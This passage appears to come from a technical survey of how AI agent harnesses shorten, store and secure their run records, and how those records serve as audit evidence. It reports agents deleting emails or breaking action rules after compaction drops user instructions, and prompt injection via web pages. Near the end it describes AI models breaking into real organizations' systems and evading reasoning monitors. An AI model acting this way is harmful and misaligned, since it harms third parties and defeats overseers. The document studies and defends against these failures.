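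The order of the prompt also affects how much computation the server can reuse. AgentFlow's published template gives the planner a one-line task description, the query, the tool descriptions, the previous steps and then the detailed instructions. The previous steps stay in the same place from turn to turn, so the server can reuse its computation for them, but each new step pushes the instructions back, so the server has to process them again. A run on a different question can reuse only the opening line, because the query comes before the tool descriptions. Moving the tool descriptions and instructions ahead of the query would fix both problems.

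The planner and verifier can't share saved results even though they read the same record, because their prompts begin with different text and the trained planner has different weights from the verifier.

Editing an early entry makes the server process that entry and everything after it again. If someone changes entry i just before turn t, the cost is:

```
tokens to process again = c(t − i)
```

The server therefore has to reprocess 49,500 tokens if someone corrects entry 1 before turn 100, and 5,000 if they correct entry 90. It does this only once per edit because it can save the results for the corrected record, so protecting the cache is not a good reason to leave a false date in place.

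Repeated changes require more processing. If the harness shows the planner only the ten latest entries, it drops the oldest at every turn once the record has more than ten. The remaining entries all move forward, and the server has to process about 5,000 tokens again. Over 100 turns this adds up to about 450,000 newly processed tokens, roughly nine times as many as with the full append-only record, even though each prompt is much shorter. A harness that needs to shorten the history can avoid most of this reprocessing by doing so rarely and in large steps.

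Caching, if it works well, also removes nearly all of the apparent saving in computation from fresh contexts. The ten subtasks of ten turns would require 46,000 newly processed tokens, compared with 49,600 for one continuous run. The remaining advantage is that each prompt is short, which matters mainly if a long prompt would make the model less accurate.

### When length affects accuracy

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Long transcripts hurt the search agents that Xia and colleagues tested, but a larger context window helped Claude Opus 4.8 on EdgeBench. Much of this evidence comes from systems with far longer histories than AgentFlow's.

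Mittal's bookkeeping experiments, mostly on old or small models, suggest how large the effect could be. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of 10-step tasks. If it declined as much as Mittal's models did on average, it would succeed on about 71% of 80-step tasks with the full history and 53% with a shortened one. But a longer task also gives the model more chances to make a mistake, so prompt length doesn't explain all of the decline with the full history.

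On AIME 2024, Li and colleagues compared AgentFlow's training with that of ToRL, a single model that reasons and calls tools over its full transcript. AgentFlow's accuracy rose steadily, while ToRL's soon leveled off and then slowly declined. AgentFlow averaged fewer than two turns on this benchmark, even at the highest turn limit, so the bounded growth of its record probably explains little of the difference.

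At 100 turns, the example record would fill about 5% of a 1-million-token window, so it would easily fit in the prompt of a current model with a window that size. However, the planner might not use all 99 entries well. To test this for AgentFlow, researchers could raise the limit to 100 turns and compare a planner that reads every entry with one that reads only the latest ten. They would need tasks that take that many turns, because most runs on the existing benchmarks would stop long before the two planners' prompts differed.

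## What is lost when the record is shortened?

When a harness shortens a long record, it removes details the planner might need, usually before anyone knows what later turns will require. *KVMem* (2026) points out that if a summary leaves anything out, two different histories can produce the same summary, and a model that reads only the summary can't tell which of them happened.

### One entry, shortened five ways

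Suppose a user asks an agent to write and publish a timeline of early space launches. At turn 4 the user adds an instruction, and the agent reads a page with a wrong date. A record like AgentFlow's, with two extra fields, might hold this invented entry:

```
"Action Turn 4": {
  "User Instruction": "Don't publish the timeline until I've checked it.",
  "Sub-Goal": "Find the launch date of Sputnik 2.",
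  "Command": "execution = tool.execute(url='[hobby website]')",
  "Source": "Unsigned reader comment on a hobby website",
  "Result": "I think Sputnik 2 went up on 3 December 1957.",
  "Verification Status": "Date found. Conclusion: CONTINUE"
}
```

By turn 60 the record is too long, so the harness shortens it. Truncation drops the oldest turns, so the instruction, the source and the wrong date disappear. Masking replaces only old tool results with a placeholder, so the planner still has the instruction and the source but not the date.

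A model-written summary might read "Timeline in progress. Sputnik 2 launched on 3 December 1957." This keeps the date but omits the instruction, the source and the commenter's doubt. Consolidation, which merges what an agent has learned into lasting memory, might store the same sentence for later runs in which the comment never appeared. With retrieval on demand, the prompt holds only an index line such as "Turn 4: Sputnik 2 launch date", and the planner sees the instruction only if it opens the entry.

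| Method | What leaves the model's view | Does the full log still hold it? | Can a reader of the view tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Whole turns | If the harness saved them elsewhere | Only from a gap in the turn numbers |
| Masking | Old tool results | If the harness saved them elsewhere | Yes, from the placeholder |
| Summary | Whatever the summarizer omits | If the harness saved the original turns | Not which details are missing |
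| Consolidation | The context of each saved claim | If the harness keeps the logs of old runs | Usually not |
| Retrieval on demand | Details, until the model opens them | Yes, because the method depends on it | Yes, if the index lists the entry |

Consolidation makes the greatest demands on storage. Shah and Kathrotia point out that the harness must keep the original turns for as long as any memory derived from them exists. Otherwise the memory will link to turns that have been deleted.

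### Masking and summaries on coding tasks

Masking, though crude, can work as well as summarizing. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects. Masking hid tool results more than ten turns old. Summarizing condensed 21 turns at a time and kept the latest ten in full. Both kept the original task in the prompt. The table gives the share of problems solved and the average cost per problem.

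| Model | Full history | Masking | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

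Masking was cheapest in four of the five set-ups. Its solve rate was close to that of summaries in all but the last set-up, where it was five points higher. In that set-up, however, agents solved fewer problems with either method than with the full history.

Masking probably works well here because tool results make up about 84% of the tokens in a coding agent's turn, and the agent can usually read a file again. Qwen3-Coder took 15% more turns with summaries than with the full history. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop. If so, they also obscure evidence an investigator would want to see.

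Masking only slows the growth of the prompt, because the commands and reasoning still accumulate. Lindenbauer and colleagues therefore tried masking first and summarizing only after a longer stretch of turns. On 50 problems, the combination cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarizing alone. The right settings depend on the harness. In OpenHands, which keeps failed retries in the history, masking did badly with a ten-turn window and matched summarizing only with a window of 58.

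The models in that study are now old, and stronger ones may gain less from masking. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) hid all but the five latest results from agents that answer questions by searching. Masking raised accuracy by up to 11.7 points when a mid-ability model had a good search engine. For the most accurate combinations of model and search engine, the gain was small or negative, and GPT-OSS-120B lost 4.8 points on GAIA. Removing old results helps a weaker model that can't ignore irrelevant ones, but a stronger model may have been using some of them as evidence. Old turns were also worth keeping for the generator in VETR, which did much worse with a short history.

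### Instructions are easy to lose

A solve rate doesn't show whether an agent has retained instructions about what it must not do. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent had tools to list, read and delete emails. Once its context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness replaced the history with a summary and sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything.

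In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before its history was compacted into a summary, but it deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues then tested compaction more broadly by placing each of 15 instructions at the start of 50 long histories in each of three settings: chat, tool use and web research. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the instruction was still there after compaction. On average, the compactors kept 17% of the instructions. Truncation to the five latest turns kept almost none. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting.

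The average may overstate the loss in ordinary use. Each chat history was made by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a summarizer could reasonably assume that an instruction from the first one no longer applied. But the loss was also severe in coding runs that had not been joined together, where no compactor kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints taken from real GitHub issues.

Two other studies suggest that the harm comes from omitting the instruction, not from shortening itself. In *Governance Decay* (2026), agents never violated a policy in the 90 cases where it survived compaction, but violated it in 38% of the 315 cases where it didn't. The language models that judged whether the policy had survived often disagreed, so the exact division between the two groups is uncertain. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) avoids this problem by controlling what the shortened context contains.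 Agents crossed the limits on their actions in 0% of runs when the shortened context kept those limits, and in 87% when it left them out.

Newer models also lose instructions, though at very different rates. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. The rules appeared only in the first message. The summarization prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist, but the average summary lacked about one of the three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. The model writes each summary from the previous one, so a dropped rule doesn't come back. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries lacked an average of 0.51 rules, GPT-5.4's 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex's 2.73. Some agents cheated, but they started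 before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why.

Salle and colleagues found much better retention in 44 real coding sessions, where the next summary kept 81% of users' 269 instructions. The losses were uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

This pattern makes sense if a summarizer keeps what the agent needs to continue. An agent can also recover the goal from the files it has already written, but those files would not show that the user wants to check the timeline before publication.

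### Keeping instructions apart from the summary

One remedy, called pinning, is to store instructions in a separate list and add that list to every shortened prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and copy out any lasting instruction. The list held 90% to 95% of the instructions, depending on the setting. They also used two-choice questions to test whether a model would follow each instruction. It chose the right answer about 54% of the time after ordinary compaction, hardly better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. Building the list took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens of history.

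Specifically asking the summarizer to include such instructions helped less, and retention in the chat setting stayed below 40%.

Shah and Kathrotia propose copying the instructions into a list before any web page or file enters the context, so that a malicious page can't change the list. If their model-based check found an instruction missing from a summary, ordinary code would block or repair it. They also warn against mixing sources in one summary. If a summary combines the user's words with text from an unknown website, the harness has to treat all of it as untrusted or lose the record of which part came from which source. Summarizing the two separately avoids this.

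An agent can still disobey a pinned instruction. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the instruction right after compaction, the email agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. If an action would do serious harm, the harness should also block it in code. The list of pinned instructions also has to be kept up to date. For example, "Don't publish the timeline until I've checked it" should stop applying once the user has checked it.

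### What better summaries can do

A summary is often good enough for finishing the task. Salle and colleagues compared ordinary self-written summaries with four alternatives on three benchmarks of long tasks. None of the alternatives reliably did better, and some did worse. On replicating research papers, GPT-5.4 scored 59% with its own summaries and 43% with summaries by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 did not score lower with the same change.

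Training can improve summaries further. In *CompactionRL*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) first tested the same agent with three different summarizers on 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 49.0% of the problems with the worst summarizer and 55.5% with the best. They then trained two models to both solve tasks and write summaries. Success rates rose by 5.5 and 6.6 percentage points over the untrained models with compaction, but these gains include any improvement in the models' coding.

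As in AgentFlow's training, the reward depends only on the outcome, so a summary that drops the user's instruction gets full reward if the tests don't check whether the user saw the timeline first. Other training methods evaluate the summary more directly. *RECAP* (2026) adds a learning signal for the effect of each compaction. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a summarizer by hiding part of the old history and having a model reconstruct it with the help of the summary. Hiding about half of the history worked best. This method rewards keeping details that the next step doesn't need, but one short instruction may still have little effect on the training signal when the history includes thousands of words of tool output.

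### How a rumor becomes a fact

Consolidation can keep a claim but lose the limits on its use. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim, such as where the user lives, but in one the user states it, and in the other it comes from a source that can't settle the matter, such as a third party's report. An agent is allowed to update the user's profile only in the first case.

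The experiment ran the histories through seven methods of writing memories, each with seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim from an unsuitable source became a memory that looked as if the user had authorized it. The remaining combination stored none of those claims. On average, this happened to 17.8% of the claims, while 8.2% were stored with a sign of their origin and 74.0% weren't stored. A stored claim was therefore about twice as likely to look authorized by the user as to keep a sign of its origin.

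Zhan and colleagues then gave the models these memories and a task that depended on them:

| What the memory contained | Prohibited actions | Permitted actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and its source, in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a label for its authority | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim, its source and the label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

When the models saw only the claim, they couldn't distinguish the two cases. Naming the source in a sentence helped only a little, while an explicit label made a large difference. In a test of the whole process, with a model assigning the labels, prohibited actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and the number of permitted actions completed barely changed, from 139 to 140.

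In tests reported in *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), agents ignored a passive tag and acted on how confidently a memory was worded, whatever its source. Zhan and colleagues' labels may have worked better because they specify a memory's permitted uses. *Manufactured Confidence* recommends keeping the original degree of doubt when writing the memory. For the timeline, that would mean storing "A reader comment puts the launch on 3 December" instead of only the date.

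Consolidation can also get the claim itself wrong. In *TRUSTMEM*, Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026) describe a memory that placed Voltaire in the 17th century when the source text said the 18th. They trained a model to update its memory, using a verifier that compares each change with the new text and the old memory. Compared with the best earlier method for each type of error, this reduced omissions by 40.1%, corrupted entries by 79.1% and unsupported additions by 50.0%. A claim can still pass all three checks without a record of who made it.

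### Looking things up again

If the details stay available outside the prompt, the model can in principle recover any of them. Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, trained a small open model to read long documents in pieces and pass parts of the work to copies of itself, with no more than 8,000 tokens in any prompt. On questions that require tallying information from across a document, it was often about as accurate as GPT-5.4 with the whole document in its prompt. It scored 56.1% to GPT-5.4's 53.9% on documents of 80,000 tokens, and 47.0% to 47.9% at 320,000, but was well behind at 160,000, with 46.4% to 55.6%. Each score is based on only 30 questions. Without special training, models generally made poor use of the same tools.

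In these tests, the model can work out from the question what to look for, but a planner that has lost the instruction about publishing has no reason to search for it. Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary, so the agent could still read all of it. Scores on replicating papers stayed about the same for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 38% to about 24%. Zhang, Xu and colleagues likewise kept every masked page in an append-only store, and their agents rarely reopened one. Retrieval therefore suits facts that a later question is about, while instructions need to stay in the context.

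### When old entries do harm

Keeping everything in view also has a drawback, because facts change. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated agents whose earlier experience became wrong partway through a series of tasks, for example because a different tool started to give the right result. The table shows success rates after the change.

| Memory | Simulated tools | Real files | User preferences |
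|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 29.8% | 83.7% |
| Append-only | 21.0% | 20.3% | 13.8% |
| TEPA | 95.0% | 95.0% | 87.2% |

TEPA gives each memory a key for its subject and a value for the claim. When enough new evidence contradicts the value under the same key, TEPA revokes the memory and moves it to an archive. The agent no longer reads it in normal use, but an investigator still can. When Zhou and colleagues switched revocation off, success with the simulated tools fell back to 21.1%.

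Fixed code, not a language model, made the decisions in these three tests. The tests show that stale memories can be worse than none for an agent that follows its memory, but they don't measure how often a language model would follow them. In a fourth test, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions about facts that had changed. It got 58.3% right with append-only memory and 89.0% with TEPA, but simply replacing each old value with the latest one worked equally well. With TEPA, it got only 4.0% right when a question required linking several facts. TEPA also depends on recognizing that two entries are about the same thing, which is harder with loosely worded text than with fixed keys.

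These results may seem to count against an append-only record, but the append-only agents did badly because they kept reading the old entries. A harness can keep an entry in the log and stop showing it, much as L3M does with the turns it rewinds. To correct the date in the timeline, it would add a marker:

```
entry 4:   Sputnik 2 launched on 3 December 1957 (reader comment)
entry 31:  Sputnik 2 launched on 3 November 1957 (space agency archive)
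entry 32:  the date in entry 31 supersedes the date in entry 4

view = everything in the log that no later marker supersedes
```

Entry 4 stays unchanged, so an investigator can still see that the planner relied on 3 December until turn 31, and why. If entry 31 turns out to be wrong, another marker can reverse the correction. If the harness had overwritten the date, any earlier step that used the original date would look inexplicable.

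The marker has to name only the date, because entry 4 also holds the user's instruction. The user's eventual approval would supersede that instruction with its own marker. The harness should also check the source of each marker. If any web page could supersede an entry, an attacker could use one to remove a true date.

### What the full log can't fix

An investigator with the full log can recover the instruction, the comment and the first date, however much the harness removed from the prompt. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that after compaction, an agent sends the model only the shortened context, because working from the full history would mean shortening it again for every request. The planner can therefore publish the timeline without the user's instruction in its context, even though the log still contains it.

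A full log can even mislead an investigator who doesn't know what the model saw. The log of the timeline run would show an instruction not to publish at turn 4 and a publication at turn 70, as if the planner had disobeyed. In the email experiment, that conclusion would usually have been wrong, because 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions had lost the instruction in compaction. An investigator who assumed disobedience might retrain the planner or block its actions when the harness was what needed fixing.

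To distinguish these cases, the harness must also log the view. Truncation and masking follow fixed rules, so the rule and its settings are enough to rebuild the prompt from the full log. A rerun may not reproduce a summary, so the harness must store the summary's text, as L3M and OpenHands do, and note which turns the summary replaced. It must also record which consolidated memories and retrieved entries it put in the prompt, and their versions. If it stores a hash of each prompt it sends, an investigator can check that the rebuilt prompt for turn 70 matches the one the planner received.

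## Can the record serve as evidence after an incident?

After an incident, the people who control the record may also be the people at fault. A customer, regulator or court therefore needs a way to verify that the record is complete and that nobody has changed it since the run. A planner can work without this assurance, even if any administrator could rewrite the memory it uses.

These two requirements need different remedies. Cryptography can show that someone altered or removed a stored entry, but it does little to show that the harness stored every event.

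### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues, who list evidence integrity among their five conditions for an audit, grade it on a four-level scale:

| Level | Protection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | Anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign | AgentFlow's published design |
| 1, append-only | The store refuses deletions and reordering, but no hash ties one entry to the next | Terrarium's blackboards |
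| 2, hash-chained | Each entry includes a hash of the one before it | Shah and Kathrotia's transfer records |
| 3, signed | Entries or batches carry digital signatures that outsiders can check | AEGIS's log of tool calls |

AgentFlow's harness adds entries in order, but Li and colleagues state no rule against changing old ones and describe no hashes or signatures, so the design is at level 0. Recomputing the memory from the original actions, results and verdicts would reveal a change only if the person who made it could not also alter those originals. Level 0 is enough for a benchmark, where nobody has a reason to falsify a run. To reach level 2, the harness would need only a hash function and one more field per entry.

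Level 1 depends on the store enforcing its own rules. A database can block deletions by ordinary users but still let an administrator turn that rule off without leaving a trace in the entries. Of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed, only two had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

### A chain of three entries

A hash chain makes later changes visible in the entries themselves. Suppose a search returns the false launch date for Sputnik 2 and the harness stores the run as three entries. The example hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

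| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search result: Sputnik 2 launched on 3 December 1957 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Python result: 60 days | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Final answer: 60 days | b204 | e95a |

```
own hash = H(previous hash, content)
```

To check the chain, a verifier recomputes each hash in order and compares it with the stored one. If someone has changed the date in entry 1 to 3 November, the new text might produce 41d8 instead of 7c1e, and the check fails. Replacing the stored hash of entry 1 only moves the mismatch to entry 2, which still contains 7c1e.

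| What someone does | Does the check fail? |
|---|---|
| Edits entry 1 | Yes |
| Deletes entry 2 | Yes, because entry 3 points to a hash that no entry has |
| Swaps entries 1 and 2 | Yes |
| Deletes entry 3 | No, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain |
| Never stores one of the searches | No |
| Stores a false result during the run | No |
| Edits entry 1 and recalculates every hash | No |

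Suppose the planner had also searched an archive that gave the correct date, but the harness failed to store that search. The three entries would still form a valid chain, and an investigator would wrongly conclude that the planner had never received the correct date.

The chain keeps a false result exactly as the harness wrote it. If the search tool did return 3 December, the record is useful because the investigator needs to know what the planner relied on. But the hash is not evidence of when Sputnik 2 flew. It also doesn't show that the tool returned that date, because a faulty or compromised harness could have written a date the tool never returned.

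An operator who controls the whole store can write a new first entry and recalculate all three hashes. A digital signature stops an intruder from doing this without the private key, but the operator often holds that key and can sign the new version. So even level 3 doesn't protect a customer from a dishonest operator unless someone else holds the key or a copy of an earlier hash. If the operator had sent e95a to the customer on the day of the run, any later version with different entries would end in a different hash, and the customer could prove that the history had changed.

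### Why the harness should write the log

A model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so Shah and Kathrotia have harness code write each record when the content moves, into a store that the agent can't modify. An agent with a command line can change any file its account can write to, which may include a log in its own working folder. For example, it could delete the log while clearing out temporary files, without intending to deceive.

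The harness can still log what a model writes, as long as it labels the text as the model's. In AgentFlow, it would need to label the sub-goals and verdicts this way.

Even with separation, an attacker who controls a web page might steer the agent to a channel that the harness doesn't log, or flood the harness with events until its buffer overflows and it drops some records. Shah and Kathrotia consider both problems open. They also exclude a compromised harness and an operator who can rewrite the store. These exclusions are reasonable for a company that debugs its own agents, but in a dispute between a company and its customer, the customer has most reason to doubt the operator.

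### Testing a flight recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder*, from September 2026, addresses that kind of dispute. The recorder chains its events and also collects them in batches of 100. It hashes the events in each batch in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash represents the whole batch. This structure, called a Merkle tree, lets an auditor check a single event with about seven other hashes instead of the full log. The recorder publishes a hash for each batch on a public blockchain, where the operator can't change it.

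The tests applied four kinds of tampering at ten places in a log of 10,000 events. The table shows the percentage of attempts detected as each layer of protection was added.

| Tampering | Structured log | With hash chain | With batch hashes | With published hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Deleting an event | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Swapping events | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
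| Showing different histories to different people | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The chain missed only the edit and the deletion at the last event, because no later event could reveal the change. The batch hash also covers that event. Two conflicting histories can each form a valid chain, so detecting the deception requires comparing them with a hash published earlier. These results follow from the design, so they mainly confirm that the code works as intended.

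The protection adds little overhead per event. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because the recorder prepared and signed a blockchain transaction at the end of each batch. Publishing hashes for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

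The batch size also determines how much past history an intruder can falsify. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves up to 100 seconds of history unpublished, and an intruder who takes over the machine can rewrite it. Batches of ten reduce this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the cheaper network to about $23. Whatever the batch size, anything the recorder writes after the takeover is unreliable.

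Many companies won't need a blockchain. *Agent Flight Recorder* recommends hash chains with write-once storage for internal audits, and notes that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for parties who already trust the same one. The paper's experiments don't compare the recorder with either alternative.

A separate test planted failures in synthetic logs and compared text search with queries on the recorder's fields. A text search for the safety check on one destructive command returned 79 matches, and a search for the delegation behind the command returned 13. Only one match in each search was relevant. The structured queries returned only the right events. The same researchers designed the failures, the logs and the queries, so real investigations may show a smaller difference. The gain comes from the fixed fields rather than the hashes, so a level 0 record with the same fields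 could provide it.

The recorder doesn't guarantee a complete record, because it can't log an action that bypasses the code that intercepts tool calls. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests running that code in isolated hardware that can prove which program it is running. An outsider could then check that the operator hadn't disabled or replaced the recorder, but an agent might still find a way to act without going through it.

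### One entry for every decision

Another approach to keeping the record complete is to send every change through a single component that must log its decision. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, June 2026) proposes this in a system called Agentic Redux. As in ESAA, agents can only propose changes. Each agent sees only part of the state, while a meta-agent with rules fixed in code sees all of it and accepts or refuses each proposal.

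Suppose two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Either purchase fits the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000. If the agents act independently, both may spend at once. The meta-agent would accept the first proposal and refuse the second. Its log would have one entry with the new state and evidence that the rules still hold, and another with the refusal and the rule the second purchase would have broken.

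Sterling proves that every decision produces exactly one entry in an append-only log, even if the agents make arbitrary or malicious proposals. An auditor can therefore treat a missing entry as evidence that the meta-agent made no such decision, which isn't possible with a log that contains only what modules happen to report.

The proof applies to the abstract design, and Sterling warns that real software has bugs. The proof also assumes that only the meta-agent can change the state, but an agent with its own access to an email account could send a message without making a proposal. The harness must still record outside information faithfully, and the proof does not cover keeping the log confidential.

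### Approvals outside the run

Some of the evidence an investigator needs comes from before the run. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. When the customer complains months later, the bank has to find out which version of the model made the recommendation, with what instructions and settings, and who had approved that version. These details are often scattered across code repositories, configuration files and emails.

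Ojewale and colleagues propose a single log that covers a model from data selection to monitoring. It records technical events, such as a training run or a change of prompt, and human decisions, such as an approval or a waiver of the usual controls. Each approval or waiver has an owner, a reason and a defined scope. Their prototype, a small Python library, stores the events in a hash-chained file. The library's verifier replays the chain and reports the first mismatch. An organization can add signatures, and if it won't share its raw logs, it can publish signed references to them.

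Such a log would complement a record like AgentFlow's, whose entries don't name the model that produced them. An entry in the longer log could name the planner's version, and each run's record could include an identifier for that entry.

Ojewale and colleagues caution that a trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. If complaints begin the week after a prompt change, the change may have caused them, but the bank still has to test that. They show that developers can add the log to existing software with little code, but they haven't yet studied whether auditors reach better conclusions with it.

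### When the logs are missing

Logs can disappear, and people often copy text without them, for example when pasting an agent's answer into an email. Nian and colleagues report a method, implicit execution tracing, that can recover part of the history from the text alone. While each agent writes, the system uses a secret key to slightly shift the agent's choice of tokens. An auditor who holds the keys can later test each passage for these statistical traces and infer which agent wrote it.

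In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, it still scored 21.5% to 24.5% on an agent-level measure, while the baseline methods scored 0% to 4.2%. This measure seems stricter than picking one agent out of four to six, because random guessing would then score 17% to 25%, well above the baselines. Even so, an attribution that is right less than a quarter of the time gives an investigator at most a lead.

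The system has to add the traces while the agents are writing, so the method doesn't work on a run that began without them. It recovers only who wrote each passage and the order of the passages. It can't be used to check whether a person approved a tool call or to repair an altered log. The method comes from the same research group as the audit framework. The tests didn't include an attacker who tries to remove the traces.

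### Deleting from a history that can't change

An append-only log is hard to reconcile with a person's right to have their data deleted. If a log entry records an agent's command that contains a customer's home address, deleting the entry breaks the hash chain. Someone who verifies the log later couldn't tell whether the break came from a lawful deletion or an attempt to hide something.

The usual solution is for the harness to store the text outside the chain and put only the text's hash in the chain. The harness can then delete the text on request, and the chain remains valid. After a deletion, an auditor can still see that the entry existed and when the harness wrote it, but not what it contained.

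A plain hash can still reveal short or predictable text. If a field holds a date of birth, anyone with the hash can compare it with the hashes of all the dates in the past century, about 36,500, and look for a match. This search doesn't work on a keyed hash without the secret key. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers and an encrypted or access-controlled store for the full text that reviewers may need.

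*Agent Flight Recorder* describes a recorder that encrypts the text of each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just those three keys. The operator can make an event permanently unreadable without removing its encrypted text, but this takes more than destroying the event's key. The recorder derives that key from a key for the whole batch, and derives the batch keys from a master secret, so an operator who keeps either the batch key or the master secret can recreate the event's key. Whether destroying keys counts as deletion under European data protection law depends partly on what the remaining metadata reveals, and the paper doesn't claim that it counts.

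Deletion is further complicated by copies, since the same address may survive in a summary or in a memory saved for later runs. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, found that research concentrates more on storing and retrieving that information than on governing or discarding it. The links between records that help an investigator trace a false memory to its source would also help a harness find every copy it has to delete.

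Recording less avoids some of these problems. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing metadata instead of raw text where possible, and recording who reads the log. But investigators may not be able to answer their questions from a record with too little text, and Nian and colleagues leave open which privacy measures preserve enough detail for an audit.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. According to Ojewale and colleagues, the logs must allow regulators to verify that a system operated within its intended purpose and obligations. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, and many systems for hiring, credit and policing are included, so the same agent could fall under the rule in one company and outside it in another. Article 12 doesn't prescribe cryptographic protection, as *Agent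 Flight Recorder* notes, so it doesn't by itself require a hash chain.

The Act as adopted in 2024 also requires providers and professional users of these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. It set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most duties for high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those duties, so they may take effect later.

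### What Anthropic's transcripts established

Investigators used run histories in several incidents in 2026. These histories were ordinary transcripts of a model's reasoning and tool calls, not shared records like AgentFlow's.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems during tests. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. In September, Anthropic published a longer investigation, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth incident.

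The transcripts were good evidence of what the models did. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 found a disposable email service, registered an account on PyPI (the public repository for Python software), and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of those systems leaked to enter a security company's database.

Finding all the incidents was harder. The first review covered about 141,000 transcripts that Anthropic thought might involve internet access, but it missed a further set. Staff discovered that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January. A company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost that run before anyone looked at it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review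 the 9.2 million flagged by the search. It found no other incident of similar severity.

The transcripts were least reliable on what the models believed. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and in July Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's own statements. Its researchers had edited the evidence in the transcript and rerun the model from those points, much like the counterfactual test proposed for AgentFlow's planner. When the edits made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

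Another model had stopped its attack in the original run after identifying the target as real. In most reruns it continued, so someone who read only the original transcript would have overestimated its caution.

The written reasoning could mislead automated reviewers too. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because of the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Separate copies of the model that saw each tool result without the earlier context were much more likely to recognize that a system was real. An investigator may therefore do better to examine the commands and results before reading the model's explanation.

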